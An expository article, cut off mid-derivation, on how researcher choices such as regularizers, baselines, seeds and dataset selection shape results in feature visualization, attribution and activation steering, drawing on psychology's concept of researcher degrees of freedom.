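# Researcher degrees of freedom in feature visualization, attribution and activation steering

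## Three ways of looking inside a neural network, and the problem of flexible analysis

Feature visualization, attribution and activation steering are methods from interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what trained neural networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Feature visualization produces an input, usually an image, that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. Attribution scores how much each part of the input, or each component of the network, contributed to an output. Activation steering changes a network's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs.

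Each method leaves many settings to the person using it. Psychologists call such choices researcher degrees of freedom, meaning decisions that a researcher could defensibly have made differently and that may change a study's result. How much of what interpretability researchers report comes from the network, and how much from the settings? This matters in practice because the AI company Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

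### What a network computes

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights fixed by training, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the new list to the next layer. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations, and they change with the input while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a language model's activations as the long lists of numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out.

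Each position in such a list is a neuron. The whole list is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. Researchers often study directions in that space instead of single neurons. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) added a neuron for "black and white" to a neuron for "mosaic" and got a black-and-white mosaic.

Most current language models are transformers. For each token (a word or a piece of one), a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Because the layers add to the residual stream rather than overwrite it, a vector that someone inserts at a middle layer stays in the sum for all the later layers to use.

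The last concept needed is the gradient, which gives, for each number in the input, the rate at which a chosen output would change if only that number changed slightly. If the gradient of a "cat" score with respect to one pixel's brightness is 0.3, then raising the brightness by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.003. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and may be badly wrong about the effect of turning the pixel completely black.

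### The three methods

In feature visualization, the researcher picks a neuron and starts from an image of random noise. The researcher computes the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to every pixel, shifts the image slightly in the direction that increases the activation, and repeats this thousands of times. The procedure searches for the image x that maximizes a(x) − R(x), where a(x) is the neuron's activation and R(x) is a regularizer, a penalty or constraint that keeps the picture from turning into noise. For example, when Olah and colleagues used this method to see what unit 143 in the layer "mixed4a" of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, responds to, they got a picture with eyes and downward-curving edges. One might infer from this picture that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads.

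Attribution starts from an output, such as the label "cat" for a photograph, and is meant to explain why the network produced it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives the example of a heatmap that highlights the cat's ears, leading a viewer to conclude that the ears mattered most. The simplest such map shows the gradient at each pixel. A common refinement starts from a baseline, a reference input such as a black image that represents no information. It moves from the baseline to the photograph in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way. The researcher chooses the path and the computer sums along it, so nothing is optimized. Other attribution methods do use optimization, to learn a mask that hides as much of the photograph as possible while the network still outputs "cat". The mask is a set of numbers between zero and one, one for each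 pixel. Both procedures can also be applied to a network's internal components instead of pixels. The highest-scoring components and connections make up a circuit, the part of the model that researchers then credit with the behaviour.

Activation steering is an intervention on a model's activations. To test whether a language model represents refusal as a single direction, a researcher records the activations at one layer while the model processes requests it refuses and requests it answers, then subtracts the average for the answered requests from the average for the refused ones. The researcher adds this difference, v, to the residual stream while the model processes a harmless request. The activation h becomes h + αv, where the steering coefficient α sets the strength of the intervention. If the model now refuses to give a recipe for pancakes, the direction has at least some causal effect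 on refusal. The researcher usually does the optimization by hand, trying several layers and coefficients and keeping the pair that changes the behaviour most without making the text incoherent. Some methods also learn v itself, by gradient descent towards the desired outputs.

Researchers also search over settings in the other two methods. They have to pick the regularizer, the number of steps, the baseline and the form of the mask. The computer's search has an explicit target, but the researchers may only be looking for a convincing picture, and they need not report that aim in the published paper.

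### Researcher degrees of freedom

The worry about that human search comes from psychology, where Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" in *False-Positive Psychology*. In one of their experiments, 20 undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, then gave their dates of birth. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040, below the conventional 5% threshold). The participants were real, the statistics were legitimate and the report was truthful, but a song cannot change anyone's date of birth. The result came from ordinary research choices, such as when to stop collecting data, which conditions to compare and which variables to control for.

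Simmons and colleagues argued that researchers can bias their results without meaning to cheat. They looked through roughly 30 articles to see how researchers decide which reaction times are "too fast" to include, and found cut-offs at 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds, among others. None of these is wrong, so a researcher who hopes for an effect can sincerely come to believe that the cut-off that produces it is the right one.

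Suppose that no effect exists, and that a researcher can run the analysis under 20 independent settings, each with a 5% chance of showing an effect anyway. The chance of at least one spurious effect is then 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real settings are not independent, because neighbouring layers carry similar activations and two baselines may yield much the same heatmap. The chance would be 5% if all 20 settings always agreed, and with ordinary positive correlation it falls between 5% and 64%.

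Simmons and colleagues simulated a small case of this. They took two measures with a correlation of 0.5 and tested each of them and their average. At least one test gave a false positive in 9.5% of samples, where three independent tests would have done so in 14.3%. Correlation is a modest comfort at best. When they let the imaginary researcher also add ten observations per group after a first look, control for gender or not, and drop one of three conditions or not, the rate rose to 61%. (That this is close to 64% is a coincidence.)

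Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that flexible analysis is a problem even for a researcher who ran only one analysis. Write T(y; φ) for a test on data y under settings φ. If the researcher fixed φ beforehand, the nominal 5% error rate holds. If the researcher ran many tests and reported the best, that is "fishing". Gelman and Loken think researchers actually compute one test, T(y; φ(y)), whose settings depend on the data, so that different data would have led to a different test. In their example, the hypothesis is that Democrats and Republicans do better or worse at mathematics depending on whether the problem concerns health care or the military. An effect among men alone fits the theory, because men are supposedly more ideological. An effect among women alone also fits, because women are supposedly more sensitive to context. The researcher tests whichever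 effect turns up, and it feels like the obvious test. Similarly, an interpretability researcher who glances at the activations and settles on layer 14, because the two kinds of prompt separate well there, has run only one analysis, but different data could have led to a different layer.

Applying this concern from psychology to neural networks still requires some care. Gelman and Loken concede that multiplicity does little damage where true differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise, and work on neural networks can come close to that. The same input gives practically the same activations every time, and running another ten thousand prompts takes a night. Much interpretability work also reports no p-values, so it has no 5% false-positive rate to inflate. But more data will not remove a disagreement between settings. Two baselines can give different heatmaps, each reproducible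 to several decimal places. The interpretability researcher is often choosing among precise answers to slightly different questions, rather than among noisy answers to a single question as in psychology, and it may be unclear which question had to be answered to support the paper's conclusion.

### Sensitivity, selection and non-disclosure

Complaints about flexible analysis often conflate sensitivity, selection and non-disclosure, which have different remedies. A result is sensitive if it changes with a setting. Selection occurs when a researcher keeps the result they prefer. Non-disclosure occurs when the researcher does not report which settings they tried or that they chose among the results.

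The article by Olah and colleagues illustrates the difference between sensitivity to analysis choices and selection of results. They compared ways of measuring distance between images, each of which gives the optimizer a different direction of steepest descent. All the directions are valid for the same objective, but switching to one of them changed the finished pictures a great deal, which shows sensitivity to that choice. They also selected pictures for random directions in activation space, which the caption describes as "hand-picked for interpretability". The caption tells readers not to infer from the pictures how often a random direction looks meaningful, and without it the pictures would mislead. In the text, they report their impression that random directions often look meaningful, but less often than single neurons do. They also listed the rest of their settings, including the 2,560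 optimization steps and the sizes of the random shifts, scalings and rotations.

A result can be sensitive to analysis choices without being biased. In *Multicurious*, a guide to analysing data in many ways at once, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) point to studies in which independent teams reached different results from the same data through defensible decisions rather than errors. Even three ways of measuring, two of cleaning the data, three statistical models and two ways of fitting them make 36 complete sets of choices, or specifications (fewer if some combinations make no sense together). A researcher who picked one of the 36 at random before seeing any result might well publish something fragile, but the choice would not be biased towards what they hoped to find.

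Sensitivity to a setting can even improve an interpretation when researchers compare the results, as it did with the supposed dog's-head neuron. When Olah and colleagues added a term that rewards differences among several optimized images, some came out without eyes and one had edges curving upwards. The neuron was apparently responding mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture were similar enough to dog fur to activate the neuron.

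Simmons and colleagues proposed a remedy for non-disclosure. They recommend that authors list every variable they collected and every condition they ran, and that authors who drop observations or add a control variable also report the result without that step. They also ask reviewers to tolerate less tidy results, which is sensible, since insisting on tidiness encourages selective reporting. They admit that none of this stops deliberate deceit. Disclosure also leaves results just as sensitive to analysis choices, though it lets readers see that sensitivity.

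### Why interpretability is exposed

Researchers usually have no known right answer against which to check an explanation of what a neuron does, so they have often judged explanations by whether they look right. Leavitt and Morcos warned early that visual inspection invites cherry-picking, intentional or not, and can act as a "Rorschach test" that reinforces a researcher's biases. They cited Simmons and colleagues and used the psychologists' term, "researcher degrees of freedom". They also noted that gradients naturally emphasize edges, which the human eye picks out anyway, so a gradient heatmap tends to look sensible whether or not it reflects anything about the model. Images computed to show what a neuron responds to can also mislead. Leavitt and Morcos borrow from Huszár the example of a neuron that responds to images of random static, even though the computed "optimal" input may be a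 plain grey square.

Plausibility is a weak test of an explanation, and this is clearest when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that attribution and several other methods can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks whose weights are still random, and which have therefore learned nothing. The title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it images of people in social situations, and found, using the standard analyses of the time, that regions of its brain predicted social emotions.

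Repeating an analysis is also easier in interpretability than in psychology. A psychologist who wants a second sample has to recruit more people. An interpretability researcher changes a line of code and looks again, and may do so thirty times in an afternoon without thinking of it as thirty analyses. The same ease allows a researcher to run thousands of specifications and report them all, as Mahale (2026) did in *Explanation Multiplicity*. Mahale sees the stability of an explanation as just the kind of claim that flexible analysis can manufacture.

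Activation steering seems less open to flexible analysis than feature visualization or attribution, because researchers can count changes in behaviour. But they still choose which prompts to test and what qualifies as a change.

Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to keep using intuition, but to turn it into falsifiable hypotheses. The claim that feature-selective neurons "are the foundation" of how networks function is unfalsifiable, because nobody knows what would contradict it. Their improved version predicts that if selective neurons are necessary for accuracy, then removing the neurons that respond to curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, in which case removing those directions should reduce accuracy more. A persuasive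 picture has much less influence when there is a prediction like this to test, but researchers must still decide how selective a neuron has to be to count, and whether removing it means setting its activation to zero or to its average.

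## Choices in feature visualization

In its general form, feature visualization is a search for the image

x* = argmax [L(x) − λR(x)]

where L(x) is the activation of the chosen part of the network and λ sets the weight of the regularizer R(x). The researcher has to define L, choose R and λ, and decide which coordinates describe x. Since no practical algorithm is sure to find the best image, the researcher also decides where the search starts and when it stops, and then which of the resulting pictures to print.

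### What to maximize

A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in the image. The filter's output at one position is a neuron, and its outputs at all positions form a channel. Olah and colleagues list five objectives: a neuron, a channel, a whole layer (the sum of its squared activations, which produces "DeepDream" pictures), a class logit and a class probability. They used channels for most of their pictures. A neuron objective rewards one copy of a pattern in one place, while a channel objective rewards copies everywhere, so the choice of objective may explain why a picture is tiled with eyes.

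The last two objectives, a class's logit and its probability, give different images. The logit z_k is the network's raw score for class k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j). Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that p_k can be high merely because the other logits are low. Suppose that "ladybird" has a logit of 5 and the only two other classes each have a logit of 4. The probability of "ladybird" is then 58%. If the search lowers both of the other logits to 0, the probability rises to 99%, though the ladybird logit is still 5. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from logits, but they were not sure that this was the reason, because the softmax might simply be hard to optimize through. They also tried an objective that is equivalent to maximizing the probability but usually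 easier to optimize. It seemed no better than the raw probabilities, which is slight evidence against the idea that optimization difficulty was the cause.

Feature visualization can also be done without maximization. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations at several layers have roughly the same distribution as those of 50 reference photographs. To visualize a class, it uses random photographs of that class, and its objective has no term for the class logit. The resulting images are much easier to recognize. For ResNet50, a separate image-and-text model identified the intended class in 67% of them, against 7% for the method of Olah and colleagues. But the reference photographs already show the class, so a recognizable dog in a *VITAL* image is weaker evidence about what the network needs to classify an image as a dog.

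Görgün and colleagues also show how much the interpretation of a visualization can depend on one option, which is to weight each activation by its relevance to the class, as computed by an attribution method. Adding the weights reduces the picture for "agaric" from a whole mushroom to little more than the cap and the colour of the spores, and they conclude that the model relies only on those. They acknowledge a trade-off between a picture that people understand and one that is faithful to the model.

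### Noise, and three ways to suppress it

With λ = 0, the search usually produces an image that looks like coloured static but strongly activates the unit. This is partly because the image has so many values that small changes add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the gradient for each is 0.01 in size, changing each value by 0.01 in the favourable direction raises the activation by about 15, and a viewer would hardly notice the change. Nothing makes neighbouring pixels change together, so the result is high-frequency noise, in which values alternate rapidly across the image.

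The network's architecture also adds a pattern. Many filters move two pixels at a time. A filter three pixels wide then covers pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 contribute twice and pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. This creates a checkerboard in the gradient, which the search copies into the image. Olah and colleagues consider this an important part of the explanation for the noise, which they say they do not fully understand.

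They sort the remedies into three families. One family, frequency penalties, penalizes the noise directly. The most common penalty is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. Both methods also remove real edges, which is a problem if the unit detects edges.

Transformation robustness means randomly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before each step of the search, so that the search maximizes the average activation over many slightly different versions. Static that produces a high activation only when its pixels are exactly aligned then adds little to the average. Researchers often combine random transformations with penalties on the image. *SALVE* (2025), for example, uses random transformations and penalizes both total variation and large pixel values.

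The amount of transformation needed depends on the network. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that deeper networks need more and larger transformations, and that no number of them is enough for modern networks. This complicates comparisons between networks. Zhu and Cangelosi ran the same procedure on four architectures. The pictures from MobileNet, a small convolutional network, contained repeated ladybirds, which they took as a sign that it relies on local features. Görgün and colleagues regard such repetition as an artifact of maximizing activations. Both could be right, since they studied different networks, but the repetition alone doesn't show which explanation applies to MobileNet.

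The third family, learned priors, uses a second model trained on real images. In one version, a generator G turns a short code z into an image, and the researcher searches over z instead of pixels. This limits the search to images that G can produce, and the results look realistic. Olah and colleagues place all these methods on a spectrum from no regularization to selecting real photographs. Weak regularization avoids misleading correlations but gives images unlike any the network receives in use. With a strong prior, the viewer may be unable to tell which parts of the image came from the network and which from the prior. For example, if a unit responds only to fur, a generator trained on animal photographs may well produce a whole dog.

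*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) expresses this trade-off as a formula. Images are drawn from a distribution proportional to p(x)·exp(βs(x)), where p(x) is the prior probability of an image and s(x) is the unit's activation. At β = 0 the images are natural and do not depend on the unit, and as β grows they activate it more strongly. Zhou and colleagues prove that for any given average activation, this distribution stays as close as possible to the prior. The researcher still has to choose β and the model that approximates p. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) relies even more on learned models, and generates a unit's preferred images without optimizing each one.

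Stronger regularization can also change what a picture seems to depict. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualized raw channels of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. One feature gave a muddy texture until they strengthened the random transformations and a penalty on unusual values, and then it gave a clean, cable-like shape. The dataset images that activate the feature also show cables, so in this case the stronger setting probably revealed something the feature responds to.

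They tuned these settings by eye, one group at a time, and kept a change only when the pictures looked better. For one setting, neither option was consistently better, so they ran every feature both ways and reported the better picture. They disclose all of this, and there is no accepted measure of interpretability they could have used instead. But they attribute any difference between the raw-channel pictures and the autoencoder pictures to the autoencoder, even though the final settings for the two differ in four places. Tuning separately gives each target the best chance of a good picture, but it makes the comparison one between two whole procedures.

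### Coordinates

An image can be described by its pixel values or, using the Fourier transform, as a sum of waves, with broad waves for large areas of light and dark and fine waves for detail. Olah and colleagues give each wave f the coefficient c_f = w_f·z_f, where z_f is the number they optimize and w_f is a weight. The weight is smaller for finer waves because natural images contain less fine detail. An inverse transform turns the coefficients into pixels.

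Let g_f be the rate at which the activation changes with c_f. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z_f is w_f·g_f. A gradient step of size η therefore changes z_f by η·w_f·g_f, and the wave itself by η·w_f²·g_f. For the same g_f, a wave with a tenth of the weight grows a hundred times more slowly. (With Adam, the optimizer that Olah and colleagues used, the factor is nearer ten, because Adam rescales the gradient in each coordinate.)

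As long as no weight is zero, the new coordinates can still describe every image, and each image activates the unit as much as before. The best images are therefore the same, but the search may reach a different one. Suppose activation has two peaks. From a plain grey start, one lies in the direction of a broad wave, with a slope of 1, and the other in the direction of a fine wave, with a slope of 2. Without weights, the first step goes mostly towards the fine wave. With weights of 1 for the broad wave and 0.1 for the fine one, the step is 1 unit towards the broad wave and 0.02 towards the fine one, so the search will probably climb towards the broad wave's peak instead.

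Red, green and blue values rise and fall together in photographs, so Olah and colleagues also measured the colour correlations in the training images and switched to uncorrelated colour coordinates. They could not tell whether their coordinates only speed up the search or also lead it to different images. The activation kept improving as they multiplied the number of steps, so the search had not converged, but the new coordinates seemed to reduce noise even with every other regularizer switched off.

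Zhu and Cangelosi credit the Fourier description itself with suppressing noise, and their formula has no weights. But without weights, the transform only rotates the coordinates, so plain gradient ascent follows the same path as it does in pixels. The steepness of the weights is therefore a separate setting, which *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) includes as the exponent α in a weight of 1/f^α.

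### Fixed magnitudes and photographic starting points

Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. People recognize objects mainly by phase. MACO, a method by Fel and colleagues, therefore fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs and optimizes only the phases. Unlike a change of coordinates, this rules out most images, possibly including the ones that activate the unit most. MACO removes λ and the weights w_f, but the researcher still chooses the photographs, the size of the random crops and the amount of added noise.

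When Fel and colleagues removed the crops and the noise, the average logit rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the pictures became less like natural photographs. They concede that a realistic picture need not be a good explanation, and that showing a spurious feature may require an unnatural picture. Still, people predicted the networks' responses better from MACO's pictures than from the older kind. Görgün and colleagues ran MACO at two resolutions and found the larger pictures more readable, yet ResNet50 assigned only 2% of them to the intended class, against 29% of the smaller ones. Other methods now use MACO as a ready-made component, such as the one in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025).

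The search can start from a photograph instead of noise. *Feature Accentuation* (Hamblin et al., 2024) starts from an image x₀ and maximizes the unit's activation minus λ‖f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x₀)‖, where f_ℓ(x) is the vector of activations at layer ℓ. The penalty keeps the network's processing of the new image close to its processing of the original. If λ is too large, nothing visible changes, and if it is too small, hallucinations replace the photograph. The useful range of λ differs between networks but hardly between images. Early layers work best for measuring the distance. Measuring it in pixels leaves faint patterns all over the picture, and using a late layer allows distortions. Hamblin and colleagues found MACO too restrictive here, so they went back to weighted Fourier coordinates.

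In their most instructive example, they picked the classes that a photograph of an iguana suppressed most, including "school bus", and maximized those. School-bus features appeared on the iguana, and a viewer could easily conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the animal. They recommend covering the irrelevant regions with a mask from an attribution method, which adds two more settings, the thresholds at which the mask begins and ends.

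### Start, stop and seed

The starting image can determine whether a visualization works. Szokalski and Modrzejewski began each search from a picture they had made by steering the same feature inside the image generator. Without such a start, the search collapsed into noise for every channel they tested. The resulting visualization therefore depends on the steering. For a feature that apparently represents human figures, one of three conditions gave plain images that resembled the starting picture.

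Stopping the optimization late can push a unit far beyond its normal range. One feature reached an activation of 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in ordinary use. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applied feature visualization to a model that predicts brain activity. The optimized images drove the predicted response of the brain's face area about four times as high as a real photograph of a face did. However, the paper used identical settings for all seven brain regions, so the differences between regions do not come from tuning each one separately.

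Text is made of discrete tokens, so a researcher cannot adjust a prompt gradually by following a gradient. Instead, the program uses the gradient to suggest replacement tokens, tries many and keeps the best. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) added a penalty for text to which a language model assigns low probability. They found no reliable rule for choosing the penalty's strength, λ, so they ran eight values between 0.1 and 10 and kept the best prompts at each level of fluency. When they searched for prompts that make the model output "dog", the most fluent was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a". The most effective began with "canine" and continued with fragments of code.

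Thompson and colleagues also ran the search 60 times on one neuron, changing only the random seed. The highest activation per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Activations above 5 come almost exclusively from phrases such as "for example", but many unrelated prompts produce activations up to 5. A researcher who ran the search once and reached only 2.4 could have labeled the neuron as responding to something else.

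Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, found the same fragility in sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. When they ran an earlier search method repeatedly from the same starting prompt, the runs typically reached activations that differed by a fifth of the feature's highest activation on the dataset. Fluent starting prompts did better than random ones in 62% of comparisons. Stronger fluency penalties made the search worse, and three raters, one of them an author, did not find the prompts easier to interpret with a moderate penalty. Their method, which maintains several separate groups of prompts, reached a higher activation than the earlier one on 70% of 486 features.

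The published settings differ widely, even among methods with similar aims:

| Work | What the search changes | Main constraints | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* | Weighted Fourier coefficients, uncorrelated colours | Shifts, scalings, rotations | 2,560 |
| Fel and colleagues | Fourier phases only | Crops, noise | 256 |
| Hamblin and colleagues | Weighted Fourier coefficients, from a photograph | Crops, noise, distance at an early layer | 100 |
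| Zhu and Cangelosi | Fourier coefficients | Shifts, scalings, rotations | 1,000 |
| Szokalski and Modrzejewski | Code of an image generator | Small transformations, two or more penalties | 100 |
| Thompson and colleagues | 12 tokens | Eight strengths of fluency penalty | 300 |
| Cardoso and colleagues | About 10 tokens | Fluency penalty that grows during the search | 25 |

### Which examples to show

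A single optimized image shows one thing that activates a unit, but the unit may also respond to others. Olah and colleagues used a diversity term to make the optimized images differ from one another. For each image, they computed a table of how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds together, and they penalized the cosine similarity between the tables. The resulting images led them to reinterpret a supposed dog-head detector as a fur detector. For a unit in a later layer, the term produced images of cats and foxes, but also cars.

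Olah and colleagues warn that the diversity term can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, by pushing the images to differ. For the dog-fur unit, the pictures without eyes are therefore better evidence than those with them. They also say that they do not yet understand the merits of the various forms the term could take.

Most researchers also compare the optimized images with real examples that activate the unit strongly, but what these examples suggest can depend on the dataset they come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221 in the final layer, the top sentences from a set of questions on the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia were about events and began with a date, and those from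 a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

Each interpretation of a neuron would have looked convincing on its own. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, against 14% of random sets. Across four datasets, however, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average. Random directions in activation space produced this illusion of a consistent meaning just as readily. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace it partly to the datasets, which occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the furthest points in any direction belong to different topics. Choosing the dataset with the highest activations does not always settle a neuron's meaning, because the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped for 38% of the pairs of datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing every interpretation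 on several datasets.

Even within one dataset, researchers must decide how high an activation must be for an example to qualify. Zhou and colleagues argue that a slight change in this threshold can change which examples are selected, and therefore what the feature appears to mean. Their theorem shows that the divergence between two such selections can be infinite, but this happens whenever one selection includes any images that the other excludes. In their simulation, a small shift in the target activation moved at most 3.5% of the probability. But when only nine or ten examples are shown, replacing a few may be enough to change the feature's label.

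### A modest grid

A researcher might choose among three objectives (neuron, channel and logit), four regularizers (total variation, blurring, a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations), three strengths for each regularizer, two coordinate systems (pixel and weighted Fourier), three stopping points and five random seeds. That makes 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 1,080 specifications, or 216 without the seeds. This count leaves out learned priors, MACO, diversity terms, learning rates and the choice of dataset. Many of the pictures would look alike, so the researcher would have far fewer than 1,080 independent chances to find something striking.

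Running the whole grid for one unit is feasible. Görgün and colleagues measured 23 to 28 seconds per image for MACO, and at that speed the grid would take seven to eight and a half hours. A layer of 500 channels would take about five or six months on the same machine.

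## Choices in attribution

An attribution method takes a model, an input and some settings, and returns a number φ_i for each part i of the input. The model is a function f with a single output, such as the logit of "cat" for a photograph x. Some researchers use the probability of "cat" instead, which can change the result, as it does in feature visualization.

### Gradients and paths

The plain gradient, φ_i = ∂f/∂x_i, leaves researchers little to choose beyond whether to keep the sign. Gradient heatmaps are often noisy, so some researchers multiply each gradient by the pixel's value, a method called gradient times input, φ_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) points out that the photograph then works as a smoothing filter that does not depend on the model. Some of the outlines in such a heatmap may therefore come from the photograph rather than the network.

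Both methods fail where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both methods give x no credit, although lowering x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradient over N copies of the photograph, each with different random noise ε_n of standard deviation σ:

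φ_i = (1/N) Σ_n ∂f(x + ε_n)/∂x_i

In SmoothGrad, the researcher chooses the number of copies N, σ and the random seed. Bansal and colleagues start from 50 copies, the original default, and a σ of 0.15. A less visible choice is whether to average the signed gradients or their absolute values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define SmoothGrad with absolute values. If a pixel's gradient is +3 in half the copies and −3 in the other half, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 3. They show that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of f, while the absolute average is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

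Integrated gradients, the method that adds up gradients on the way from a baseline x′ to the input x, addresses the flat stretches. The usual path is a straight line:

φ_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

With a baseline of 0, the gradient of the function that levels off is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 1/2, by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the whole output. In general, the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

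Researchers approximate the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Researchers can use completeness to check whether they need more steps, because the attributions should add up to the difference in output between the baseline and the input.

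The straight-line path from baseline to input is also a choice. Any smooth path between them satisfies completeness, but different paths divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with the same role and the same values. Some methods give up that guarantee for other advantages. Guided integrated gradients, for example, uses the model's gradients to choose a path that avoids stretches where they are uninformative.

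### Hiding parts of the input

In occlusion, which needs no gradients, the researcher covers a patch p of the photograph, usually with a grey or black square, and records the drop in the score, φ_p = f(x) − f(x without p). The researcher chooses the size of the patch, the distance between positions and the colour of the square. The pixels around a small patch may still reveal what it hides, while a large patch hides more but locates the evidence less precisely.

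LIME hides many parts at once. It divides the photograph into segments, makes copies with random sets of segments hidden, and fits a simple linear model g to the scores. Let z_i be 1 if segment i is visible and 0 if not. LIME chooses g(z) = φ_0 + Σ φ_i z_i to minimize

Σ_z π(z) · [f(x_z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where x_z is the copy with the hidden segments replaced, π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω(g) penalizes complicated models. The researcher chooses the segmentation, the replacement, the number of copies, both functions and the seed. Segmentation alone can change the heatmap, as Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, illustrate with a photograph of a single grain.

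SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the parts in S are present, and d the number of parts. Then

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. In other words, one adds the parts in a random order, notes how much the output changes when i arrives, and averages over all orders. There are 2^d possible sets, so beyond about 20 parts researchers generally sample, which adds a sample count and a seed.

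The most consequential choice is usually how to define v(S), because the network needs some value for the inputs outside S. Suppose a model computes f = x1 and ignores x2, but in the data x2 is always a copy of x1. Both average 0, and the input is (1, 1). If the researcher replaces absent values with independent draws from the data, x1 gets an attribution of 1 and x2 gets 0. If the researcher infers absent values from the visible ones, x1 can be recovered from x2, so each gets 1/2. The first method describes which inputs the model uses, and the second describes how informative each input is about the output. Sarpong and Commey recount an unresolved dispute over the two methods. One side objects that the second confuses association with causation, and the other objects that the first tests the model on inputs that never occur.

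### Passing scores backwards and learning masks

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. A neuron j with relevance R_j divides it among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions z_ij = x_i w_ij:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

The basic rule in layer-wise relevance propagation divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 2 and receives contributions of 3 and −1, the rule passes back 3 and −1. A common variant counts only positive contributions and passes back 2 and 0, which removes the evidence against the class. Other variants add a small constant to the denominator for numerical stability or give positive contributions extra weight. Researchers choose a rule for each layer and often use several in one network.

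Meaningful Perturbation, a method by Fong and Vedaldi, learns a mask m, in which 0 leaves a pixel unchanged and 1 blurs it fully, by minimizing

f(x_m) + λ Σ_i m_i + μ TV(m)

where x_m is the partly blurred photograph and TV is the total variation from the section on feature visualization. The λ term keeps the hidden area small and the μ term keeps it smooth. The researcher also sets the blur radius, the number of iterations and the random seed. Bansal and colleagues give the original defaults as a radius of 10 and 300 iterations.

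A researcher could instead look for the smallest region that preserves the score. If either of a cat's ears is enough for the network, the smallest region to hide must include both ears, while the smallest region to keep needs only one.

### One function, three baselines

Even a function of two inputs can show how much attributions depend on the baseline. For example, f(x1, x2) = x1 · x2 outputs 2 at the point (2, 1).

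With the baseline (0, 0), the straight line runs through the points (2α, α). The gradient with respect to x1 is x2, which equals α along the line, and the gradient with respect to x2 is x1, which equals 2α. So

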